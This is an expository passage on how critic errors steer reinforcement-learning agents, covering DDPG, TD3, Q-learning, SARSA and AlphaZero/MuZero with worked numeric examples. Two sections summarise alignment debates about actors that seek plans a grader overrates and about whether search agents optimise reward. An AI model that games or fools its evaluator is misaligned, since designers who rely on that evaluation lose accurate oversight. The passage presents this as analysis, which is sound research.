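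Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the paper that introduced TD3, prove that this tends to produce overestimation. They compare two small updates of equal size, one following the critic's slope and one following the true slope. Following the critic raises the critic's estimate at least as much as following the true slope does, but raises the true value no more. If the critic does not underrate the policy that the true slope would produce, it must overrate the policy that its own slope produces. At the junction, a step of 0.1 from the midpoint gives:

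| Update | New action | Critic's estimate | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the critic's slope | 0.4 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Following the true slope | 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Q-learning overestimates for a similar reason, since the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be one with a positive error. An actor moves toward overrated actions more gradually and reaches only those on its path. Suppose the critic is correct except for a narrow peak, 3 points high and 0.02 wide, centred on $a = 0.3$. An actor that starts at 0.2 and takes small steps climbs the peak and stops there, where the critic's estimate is 7.6 and the true return is 4.6. An actor that starts at 0.5 moves to 1 and never encounters the peak.

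In longer tasks, the critic's overestimates can feed back into its own training. The critic's target for each step includes its value estimate for the actor's next action, and the actor has learned to output that action because the critic assigns it a high value. The overestimate spreads to earlier states, and later actor updates follow the new estimates.

To measure overestimation, Fujimoto and colleagues ran DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking robots. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the discounted returns the policy earned, averaged over 1,000 runs. DDPG's critic clearly overestimated on both robots. The earlier DDPG paper had found that the estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, although DDPG often still learned good policies there.

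A further experiment on Hopper suggests that the critic's interaction with the actor matters more than bootstrapping alone. With the policy held fixed, the critic's estimates converged to similar values whether the target networks changed slowly or quickly. When the actor learned from the critic, fast-changing target networks made the estimates diverge.

### TD3's remedy and current practice

TD3 makes three changes to DDPG. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It updates the actor less often than the critics, normally once for every two critic updates, so that the critics can correct some of their errors first. It also adds a little noise to the next action in the target:

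$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s', \mu'(s') + \varepsilon\big).$$

Suppose one critic values room R at 7 and the other at 5. Taking the minimum lowers the target for turning right at J from 7 to 5, below the 6 for turning left. If the second critic instead values R at 6.5, the target is 6.5 and turning right still looks better. The minimum helps when the two critics make different mistakes, but their mistakes often overlap because they learn from the same buffer.

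The noise reduces the effect of narrow peaks. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the peak at 0.3 adds about 0.06 to the average target for earlier states, instead of 3. But the peak remains in the critic's estimate, and the actor still follows the slope of one critic, with no noise added to the action.

Fujimoto and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured the average return at the end of training:

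| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum of two critics | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without all three | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates made the largest difference on three of the four robots and almost none on HalfCheetah. It can make the critics underestimate values, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider far less harmful than overestimating them, because the actor moves away from underrated actions and their values do not spread to other estimates. But the agent may rarely try a good action that the critics underrate, so the error can persist.

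SAC also takes the minimum of two critics, and uses it in both the actor's update and the critics' targets. The technique is still standard. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) builds its algorithm on TD3, and *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) extends the minimum to critics that predict a distribution of returns, where it proved crucial for stable training. *ADDQ* (2025) tried a gentler correction on simulated robots, which performed better than a single critic but worse than the minimum of two.

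*Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) proposes a replacement target intended to control overestimation better, and *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the critic's weights instead. But less overestimation does not guarantee a better agent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) found this for agents that choose actions directly from the critic, and TD3's results on HalfCheetah suggest the same.

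Critic errors also cause trouble without bootstrapping. Shah and colleagues ran over 33,000 experiments on a one-step task, tuning a pump controller in a water treatment plant, so the critic only had to learn the immediate reward. Agents whose actors relied entirely on the critic still varied widely from run to run, and larger, more accurate critics reduced the variation. Giving the observed reward a weight of 0.3 in the actor's update and the critic 0.7 recovered most of the lost performance, and a reward weight of 0.9 worked best. At the junction, 0.3 would be slightly too little because, as with GAE, the weight has to exceed 1/3 before a left turn gets more credit than a right turn.

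In the same experiments, a common default, training policies with normally distributed actions through the critic's slope, was among the least reliable combinations. When the algorithm clipped such actions to the allowed range, SAC achieved higher returns by weighting scores than by following the slope. A task with one step and no states may not represent robot control, but it isolates the effect of the critic's errors on the actor.

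### Agents that aim at a grader's output

Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have debated a more general version of this problem. Suppose designers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an actor whose only goal is to find plans with high grades. Opponents of this design argue that the actor has a reason to look for plans the grader overrates. A plan that produces no diamonds but gets an enormous grade serves the actor's goal better than one that produces many diamonds and gets a lower grade.

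The argument relies on a selection effect called the optimiser's curse. Choosing the highest-rated of many options favours overrated ones, and the effect grows with the number of options. A more capable actor searches more plans and finds worse errors in the grader's ratings. Improving the grader helps only if it has no faults that the actor can find, which these researchers consider unrealistic when plans can be long and varied.

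They contrast this actor with an agent that wants diamonds. That agent also has to estimate what its plans will achieve, and it can be wrong. But a plan that only fools its estimate does not get it diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid such plans and to check estimates that look too good. Similarly, a child who wants to work hard and one who wants only a parent's good opinion may behave alike until the second learns to manipulate the parent.

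The argument applies only to a trained agent whose goal is a high rating itself. Grades used in training change the agent's parameters, but the resulting agent may or may not care about grades. An agent can also rate a few plans and pick the best without having a high rating as its goal.

A trained DDPG actor maps a state to an action without computing the critic's estimate or searching for ways to raise it, so it is not an example of the design. The selection effect still applies to the training algorithm, because each actor update increases the critic's output whether or not the return increases. At the junction, this leads to the most overrated action. The search during training is much weaker than the one in the argument, since it follows the critic's gradient from the current action instead of comparing all possible plans. A steering angle also offers fewer ways to get an undeserved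 high score than a long written plan does. If the agent keeps exploring, the rewards from overrated actions correct the critic.

Other researchers object that giving an agent the right values faces the same difficulty, because designers have to evaluate behaviour to train those values, and a faulty evaluation can reinforce the wrong ones. Defenders of the argument reply that aiming at a grader requires both a sound grader and an actor that aims at it, whereas an agent that wants diamonds requires only the right goal. The objectors answer that this count is misleading because both approaches depend on accurate evaluation. DDPG supports part of the objection, because the critic's error determines what the actor does even though the actor has no goal of pleasing the critic.

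Defenders also claimed that an agent seeking high grades works against itself. An objector pointed out that an agent that cares only about grades loses nothing by fooling the grader. A defender accepted the point, which leaves the conflict between the agent and its designers.

Another objection is that searching for high-scoring plans is useful, so developers will do it and someone has to make it safe. Defenders answer that an agent can plan without searching every possibility, as people do when they consider two or three options. But people who consider few options still join cults and fall for bad ideas, and a very capable AI system might have to search far more widely than any one person.

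One participant suggested that methods like SAC avoid the problem, since choosing the single highest estimate under uncertainty amounts to selecting noise. The junction example supports this only to a limited extent. At a temperature of 1, SAC's policy turns right, into the wrong room, 73 per cent of the time instead of always. If the critic overrated R enough to put it 10 points ahead of L, the policy would turn right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Another participant made the same point about large differences in estimated value.

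### What the critic's slope leaves in the actor

During training, DDPG's critic fits its estimates to the rewards the agent receives, so a reward of 4 for an action valued at 7 lowers the estimate, as it would in any other learning critic. The next actor update works in the opposite direction, changing the agent's behaviour to raise the estimate. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) accordingly treats the critic's output as the agent's objective function. However, raising the estimate does not necessarily make it more accurate. The estimate is highest for the action fully right, at 7, and this is also where it is furthest from the actual return.

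Like PPO's critic, DDPG's critic has no direct role in selecting actions, unless a designer has it choose among several of the actor's proposals. But it influences the actor more strongly during training, because rewards affect the actor only through the critic. In DDPG and TD3, this influence depends on how steeply the critic's estimates change with the action, measured at the actions the actor outputs. Raising all the estimates at a state by the same amount leaves the actor's update there unchanged, but changing their slope can reverse it.

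After the actor has learned to steer fully right, correcting the critic to $4 + 2a$ changes the agent's behaviour only if training resumes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's slope of +2 then moves the steering from fully right to fully left in five updates.

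## Critics that choose the action directly: Q-learning

Unlike DDPG, a Q-learning agent has no actor. It takes whichever available action has the highest estimate from the critic, so correcting an estimate can change its next move. At the junction, the critic's error makes this agent turn right on the first run.

### One set of estimates with two uses

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. Q-learning then updates the critic as follows:

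$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

When it acts, the agent chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a).$$

The agent uses the highest estimate in the current state to choose its action. It uses the highest estimate in the next state as a substitute for the rewards still to come, which makes that estimate part of the target for learning. (If the run ends at $s'$, the target is just the reward.)

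The agent stores no policy apart from its Q-values. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) say that these values "implicitly define" the greedy policy, and warn that early in training they may not reflect that policy accurately. At the junction, the greedy policy is to turn right because the estimate for that action is 7, but turning right earns 4.

Watkins and Dayan prove that the estimates converge from any starting estimates to the action values of the best policy if the critic is a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace, for example as $1/n$ on the $n$th try.

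An agent that always takes the highest-valued action stops trying the others. If its critic correctly values room R at 4 but values room L at 3, the agent never enters L and never discovers that L is worth 6. The usual remedy is an $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the highest-valued action otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this agent turns left into L about once in 20 runs. At a step size of 0.5, the first such visit raises the estimate for left from 3 to 4.5, which makes left the highest-valued action.

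DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven video games using only screen images as input. The network takes the last four frames and outputs a value for each possible action, so the agent can choose the greedy action after a single pass through the network. The games had between 4 and 18 possible actions. DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

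A critic that picks actions also determines its own training data. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if an agent's highest-valued action is to move left, most of its new experience comes from the left-hand side. If an update then makes moving right the highest-valued action, the data shift to the right too. This feedback can trap the parameters in a poor solution or make them diverge. DQN reduces this problem by training on random samples from a replay buffer of the last million frames, which averages over many past versions of the policy. DDPG later adopted the replay buffer. The 2015 version of DQN also uses a target network, but updates it by copying the critic at intervals instead of changing it gradually as DDPG does.

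Mnih and colleagues changed all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 during training so that they could use the same settings for every game. At the junction, this would change the rewards of 6 and 4 to 1, so even a perfectly fitted critic would rate the two rooms equally.

### The junction with learning on and off

Let the turn and its reward count as one step, with a step size of 0.5 and no random exploration. The misjudged critic values left at 6 and right at 7, so the agent turns right and collects 4. The update lowers the estimate for right to

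$$7 + 0.5 \times (4 - 7) = 5.5.$$

On the next run left has the higher estimate, and the agent turns left from then on. Its estimate for right stays at 5.5, still 1.5 too high, because it never goes back to R. That error no longer affects its choice. Over 100 runs, the agent earns $4 + 99 \times 6 = 598$.

If engineers freeze the parameters before the first run, the agent starts with the same estimates and makes the same first turn, so someone who watched only that run could not tell the two agents apart. But the reward of 4 no longer changes the estimates, so the agent turns right on every run and earns 400.

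While the agent is still learning, its estimate of 7 leads it to R, and the reward there corrects the estimate. The agent gets this evidence because it acts on the estimate. Once learning is frozen, the estimate still leads the agent to R, but the reward no longer corrects it.

The critic takes longer to correct its estimate when the reward comes one step after the turn. On the first run, the critic still values R at 7 when the agent arrives there, so the estimate for turning right stays at 7. The reward then lowers the critic's estimate inside R to 5.5. On the second run, this lower value reduces the estimate for turning right to 6.25, which is still above 6. On the third run, the estimate for turning right falls to 5.5. The agent therefore makes three wrong turns instead of one before it switches to left.

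### Errors in order and errors in level

The greedy choice depends only on which estimate is highest. At the junction, if the critic overestimated the value of turning right by 1.9, putting it at 5.9, the agent would still turn left. As with DDPG, adding 100 to both estimates would also leave the choice unchanged.

Q-learning uses the highest estimate at a state to update the values of actions that lead there. Suppose that at state K, the agent can either go to J for no immediate reward or take an exit with a reward of 8. With correct values of 6 and 4 at J, the agent learns that going to J is worth 6, so it takes the exit. If the critic adds 3 to both estimates at J, making them 9 and 7, the agent would still turn left at J, but it learns that going there from K is worth 9. It then skips the exit and receives 6 instead of 8.

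van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, make the general point that overestimating every value equally might do no harm. In practice the errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping then passes on wrong information about which states are better than others.

The dueling DQN, a variant that Murphy describes, computes the two parts of an action value separately. One output estimates the state value $V(s)$ and the others estimate an advantage $A(s,a)$ for each action. The network combines them as

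$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \max_{a'} A(s,a').$$

With this formula, $V(s)$ equals the highest action value, so it alone supplies the target for earlier states, while the advantages alone determine the choice. The misjudged critic at J would have a state value of 7 and advantages of −1 for left and 0 for right. The correct numbers are 6, 0 and −2. (In practice, subtracting the average advantage works better than subtracting the maximum.)

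### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Taking a maximum overstates value even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose noise adds or subtracts 2, with equal probability, from the true values at J. The estimate for left is then 8 or 4, and the estimate for right is 6 or 2. If the errors are independent, four cases are equally likely:

| Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Highest estimate | Greedy choice |
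|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 8 | Left |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | Left |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Right |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Left |

The highest estimate averages 6.5, although the better room is worth only 6. Researchers call this overestimation maximisation bias. The greedy policy also picks the worse room in a quarter of the cases, so it earns only 5.5 on average.

The bias usually grows with the number of actions. When all $m$ actions have the same true value and their errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. This is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of some Atari games. Van Hasselt et al. prove that the bias can occur even without independent errors. If the true values are equal and the errors sum to zero but are not all zero, at least one error is positive, so the highest estimate is too high. With a mean squared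 error of $C$, it is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$.

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt gave a Q-learning agent playing roulette 170 ways to bet a dollar and the option to leave the table with a reward of $0. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so leaving is the best action. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, with a learning rate of $1/n$, the agent valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67, so a greedy agent with these values would never leave. Every bet leads back to the same table, so the highest of these estimates enters the target for every bet. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60, which was still far too high.

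Double Q-learning keeps two critics, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and trains them on different experience. A random draw decides which one to update at each step. When it is $Q_A$'s turn, $Q_A$ selects the next action and $Q_B$ supplies its value:

$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big) - Q_A(s,a)\,\big].$$

An action that $Q_A$ overrates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overrated by $Q_B$, provided that their errors are independent. In the example with noise of 2, $Q_A$ selects left in three cases out of four and right in the fourth. $Q_B$ values left at 6 and right at 4 on average, so the target averages

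$$0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 4 = 5.5.$$

The estimate of 5.5 is 0.5 below the value of the better room, but it is exactly what an agent following $Q_A$ would earn. Van Hasselt proves that the method underestimates the best value whenever the first set of estimates sometimes selects a worse action. On the roulette task, double Q-learning converged much faster than ordinary Q-learning, without significant underestimation.

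Double DQN brings the idea to neural networks without training a second critic. The current network selects the next action and the target network evaluates it. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared each method's value estimates with the returns the trained agents obtained on six Atari games. DQN's estimates ended up consistently too high, sometimes enormously, while Double DQN's were much closer to the returns. In two games with extreme overestimation, DQN's scores fell when the overestimation began.

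These games were deterministic, so random rewards could not explain the errors. In a separate demonstration without noise, the researchers took ten actions with identical true values and fitted a curve for each action to exact values at a different set of states. Each curve was slightly wrong between its data points, and at almost every state the highest of the ten curves was above the true value.

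The target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two share many errors and some overestimation remains. *Deep Double Q-learning* instead trains two sets of action values on separate batches, and each set uses the other to compute its targets. The two sets share most of a network but have separate output layers. This method reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

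Value estimates can still be wrong when selection and evaluation are separated. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that, with approximation errors, double Q-learning can have several sets of values that its updates leave nearly unchanged, so learning may stall at a wrong one. The version that takes the lower of two estimates, as TD3 does, can have the same problem.

### SARSA and the value of what the agent does

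Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action from the next state onwards. An agent that explores doesn't always do that. SARSA uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

SARSA is named after the sequence in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. It is an on-policy method, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following. Q-learning is off-policy because, as Singh et al. explain, it can update its estimates using actions the agent did not execute.

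Suppose the critic has the correct values at J, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 makes the agent turn the wrong way on 10 per cent of runs. Q-learning values the step from K to J at 6. SARSA values it on average at $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 4 = 5.8$, which is the average reward the agent will get from that step onwards while it keeps exploring. If the exit at K gives a reward of 5.9, an agent using SARSA will prefer to exit, while one using Q-learning will prefer to go on to J. Going on yields more reward than exiting only once the agent stops exploring.

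In a textbook example, an agent has to walk from one end of a cliff to the other, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so its random exploratory steps sometimes make it fall. SARSA's value estimates account for falls caused by exploration, so it learns a longer path further from the edge and scores higher during training. If both agents gradually stop exploring, they end up on the shortest path.

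SARSA still has maximisation bias if the same noisy estimates determine the next action and supply its value, because overrated actions then enter the target more often than underrated ones. In the example with noise of 2 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average SARSA target is 6.2, but the agent earns only 5.4. When the next action is always greedy, SARSA's target is the same as Q-learning's.

### Control, influence and the choice rule

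While a Q-learning agent is learning, it updates the critic's estimate when the estimate disagrees with the reward. The critic's estimates also determine how the agent acts, so lowering the estimate for right from 7 to 5.5 changes its next turn. Until engineers freeze its parameters, the critic is therefore like a "besire", a mental state that both changes in response to evidence and motivates action.

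Whether a change to the critic's estimates has a lasting effect on training depends on how much the agent explores. If a purely greedy agent values R correctly at 4, lowering its estimate for L from 6 to 3 partway through training makes it turn right permanently. Under the conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem, however, the agent recovers from any such change, because the estimates converge to the same values from any starting point. So although the critic determines every greedy choice during training, changing its estimates partway through does not affect the policy that training eventually produces. The theorem does not guarantee this for real training runs, which are finite and use neural networks.

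One objection to calling this critic desire-like is that it only predicts, while the choice rule directs the action. The critic outputs 6 for left and 7 for right, and the agent turns right because a line of code selects the larger number. If that line selected the smaller number, the agent would turn left with the same critic. A soft Q-learning agent, which chooses at random but favours higher estimates, would turn left about 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. The predictions are identical in all three agents, so the difference in behaviour must come from the choice rule.

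The learning theory gives the objection some support. Watkins and Dayan's theorem is about how an agent learns action values, and it applies even if the agent always chooses its actions at random. Such an agent would learn which room was better but would not use that knowledge to choose its actions.

However, the greedy rule is the same at every junction and in every task, so it cannot explain why this agent turns right here. Explaining that requires the estimate of 7. Similarly, the food call of Millikan's hen moves the chicks only if they are disposed to come when called. If a signal that depends on such a disposition could not direct behaviour, the call would not direct the chicks either.

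A defender of the objection can reply that beliefs also make this kind of difference. Someone who wants money and believes the room on the right pays more will turn right, and the belief explains the direction without being a desire. On this view, the rule supplies the agent's one standing desire, which is for reward, and the agent has many beliefs about how to get it.

But the rule selects the largest number, whatever that number measures. If engineers trained the critic to estimate penalties, the same rule would lead the agent to the room with the highest estimated penalty. The agent pursues reward only because its designers combined this rule with a critic trained to estimate reward. Neither part alone produces that aim, so it is hard to assign the desire to the rule and only a belief to the critic.

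The two parts are also less separate than the objection implies, because the training target can depend on the choice rule. Suppose an agent with correct values at J starts choosing the action with the lowest estimate there, and so earns 4. A SARSA critic that keeps learning will lower its value for the K-to-J step from 6 to 4, because it predicts what the agent will earn under the rule the agent follows. A Q-learning critic will keep that value at 6, because its target still uses the highest estimate at J, so it predicts the result of a greedy policy that the agent no longer follows.

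The test for control holds the choice rule fixed and varies only the estimate. It can therefore show that the estimate affects which actions a particular agent chooses, but not that the estimate would direct anything by itself. The same critic would have no control in an agent that always acts at random.

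## Critics that score positions in a search: AlphaZero and its successors

A Q-learning agent compares the critic's estimates for the currently available actions and looks no further ahead. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, explores possible continuations before every move. It uses a critic to score the positions where it stops exploring, or the actual result if it reaches the end of the game. At the junction, an agent like this can find out that room R gives a reward of only 4 without going there, if it searches far enough.

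### One simulation

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. It has a neural network and a simulator that applies the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network's two outputs. The first gives each move a probability $P(s,a)$. The second, the critic, estimates the outcome $v(s)$ of the game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

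Before each move the program runs many simulations (800 in training), which build up a tree of possible continuations. For every move in the tree it stores a visit count $N(s,a)$ and an average value $Q(s,a)$. A simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree, at each position choosing the move

$$a = \arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right],$$

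where $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to the moves from $s$. This is the PUCT formula (for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). The first term favours moves that have scored well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move's own visits accumulate. In the version that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) give in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the factor $c$ rises very slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800.

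When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The network's probabilities become the priors for the moves from there, and the critic's estimate becomes the score of the simulation. Older versions of this method, Monte Carlo tree search, usually played on to the end of the game with moves chosen at random or by simple rules, which gave a very noisy score.

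The program then passes the score $G$ back up the tree and updates every move on the path:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{N(s,a)\,Q(s,a) + G}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a)+1.$$

In a two-player game, the sign of $G$ alternates from level to level because a position good for one player is bad for the other.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. A move can have a high average from one or two lucky scores, but it collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search continues. During training, the program instead picks moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visit counts or to a power of those counts, so that its games vary.

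Training then moves the critic's estimates towards the final results of these games, and the network's move probabilities towards the share of visits the search gave each move. The updated network guides the next round of searches. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program with a hand-designed evaluation function, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

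### The junction under search

Entering a room is one step, and collecting its reward is the next. The first simulation to enter a room ends there and returns the critic's estimate, which is 6 for L and 7 for R. A search that stops at the rooms turns right because R has the higher estimate. Later simulations go on to the reward, which ends the run, so they return the real payoff.

Suppose the search has visited each room once, both turns have a prior of 0.5, and $c$ is 1. The PUCT scores are 6.35 for left and 7.35 for right, so the third simulation goes right. It passes through R, reaches the payoff of 4, and lowers the average for turning right to 5.5.

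| Simulations | Visits to L | Visits to R | Average for left | Average for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | Right |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | Left |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | Left |
| 15 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | Left |
| 16 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Left |

The agent takes the turn with more visits, or the one with the higher average if the visits are equal. After three simulations, left already has the higher average, but R still has more visits, so an agent that had to move then would turn right. The bonus for R keeps growing while R goes unvisited, and on the sixteenth simulation it is large enough that the search tries R again.

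After $n$ visits, the average for turning right is $4 + 3/n$. The critic's error has less weight in the average with each real payoff, but it never disappears.

Correcting the error takes longer when the reward is further away. Suppose R contains ten positions in a row before the reward, and the critic values each at 7. Once the search has passed them all, the average after n visits is $4 + 30/n$, so R needs 16 visits before its average falls below 6. If each of those positions offers two moves, R contains 1,023 misjudged positions. A search that spread its visits evenly would score all 1,023 before reaching a payoff, which would take more than AlphaZero's 800 simulations.

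### Errors that averaging removes and errors it keeps

A search uses the critic to score the states that different actions lead to, then compares the scores. If the critic overrates R by 3 and scores L correctly, the comparison is off by 3 in R's favour. An error in a baseline, by contrast, cannot favour either turn on average.

Overrating both rooms by 3 would not change the choice between them. But, as with bootstrapping, a uniform overestimate makes a search avoid finishing, because the search scores endings by their real results and unfinished lines by the critic's inflated estimates.

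Averaging gives some protection against isolated errors. If the critic scores one position in a hundred 3 points too high, and the search visits each position once, the average is only 0.03 too high. A search that backed up only the highest score could carry the whole error up the tree. PUCT partly undoes this protection because it sends more simulations towards moves with high scores, although these simulations also examine what follows the overrated position. If the critic scores all hundred positions 3 points too high for the same reason, the average is also 3 points too high, and more simulations of the same kind do not help.

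Self-play can also introduce errors into the critic. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, point out that AlphaZero trains its critic on games that include random exploration, but in competition it plays the move its search visited most. As in SARSA, the critic learns the value of a policy that sometimes makes bad moves. In a small task where the critic was a table of values, training on AlphaZero's original target failed to find the best policy. Training on a target based on greedy play in the search tree found it, and also led to stronger play and faster learning in the board games Connect-Four and Breakthrough.

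### MuZero: search in a learned model

AlphaZero needs a simulator that implements the game's rules. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns three functions instead. The first turns what the agent observes, such as a board or video-game screens, into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs as it does in AlphaZero, except that the second function replaces the simulator.

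Schrittwieser and colleagues train all three together. They take a recorded sequence of play, feed its real actions into the model for five steps, and adjust the parameters so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match the recorded rewards, the later returns and the search's visit shares. A hidden state only has to support these predictions, so it need not contain enough information to redraw the board.

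At the junction, whether more search corrects the critic now depends on the model. If the model has learned that R gives a reward of 4, the second visit lowers the average to 5.5, as before. If it has generalised from better rooms and predicts 7, every visit returns 7, and more simulations will not correct the error. AlphaZero's search stops at the end of a board game and takes the result from the rules, but MuZero uses its network's predictions even there.

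MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat R2D2, the strongest earlier agent without a model, in 42 of 57 Atari games. In a test on Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, but kept the network the same size. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

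### How much strength comes from search

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor from 2017, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. By the usual Elo formula, that gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. AlphaZero then beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

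Newer networks play much better without search. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's best network at the time matched a top-100 European player without search and, with 4,096 visits per move, was much stronger than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a KataGo network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to be superhuman. Search still adds a lot of strength, and KataGo's developers estimate in 2026 that each doubling of speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points.

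The benefit of more search depends on the task and the model. MuZero's play in Go kept improving when the search ran for up to 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer than in training. On Atari, its performance levelled off at about 100 simulations and then declined slightly, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, where it acts on its move probabilities alone. Its policy had learned much of what earlier searches found during training.

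### Does the search optimise reward?

Researchers in AI alignment disagree about whether a program like AlphaZero optimises reward. The dispute grew out of an argument about policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. In these methods, reward changes the actor's parameters, but the trained actor need not represent reward or pursue it. Under the definition used in that argument, an agent is a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. An agent that earns a lot of reward because it likes putting rubbish in the bin would not meet this definition.

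Opponents of the argument cite AlphaZero as a counterexample. They argue that with enough simulations, its tree reaches every possible ending, each ending is scored correctly under the rules, and the network's errors no longer affect the result. On this view the network is a cache, which saves the program from recomputing results but does not change what it computes. The opponents also point out that when such programs are ahead in Go, they give up stones or territory to make the win safer, and when they are behind, they take large risks. Their trees back up only wins and losses, so the programs maximise the chance of winning rather than the margin, and they abandon a rule of thumb such as "capture pieces" when the search shows that it loses.

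Sceptics reply that AlphaZero's search mostly maximises the output of a learned evaluator. Training fitted the evaluator to reward, but it might have learned to track something correlated with reward, such as winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger. They accept that a program that searched directly on reward would optimise reward, and give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. They care about how much of the optimisation comes from this kind of search. Their opponents answer that the evaluator's estimates come from reward, and that learning and search eventually correct them.

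At the junction, which side is right depends on the search budget. After two simulations, the agent relies on the evaluator and chooses the wrong room, but after five, it chooses the right room based on the actual rewards.

The comparison with a cache is also inexact. A cache holds results that the program has already computed, but the network has to generalise from other positions to estimate ones that no search has examined, so its estimates can be wrong from the start.

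Changing the reward after training separates the two views more clearly. Suppose the critic correctly estimates the value of L as 6 and R as 4, and engineers then freeze its parameters and cut the payoff in L to 1. A frozen Q-learning agent keeps turning left. An AlphaZero-style agent whose simulator includes the new payoff encounters it on the second visit to L, which lowers L's average to 3.5, and by the fifth simulation the agent turns right. It has adapted to the new reward without any learning. If the payoff lay beyond the reach of the search, the agent would keep turning left because the critic's estimates would still reflect the old reward.

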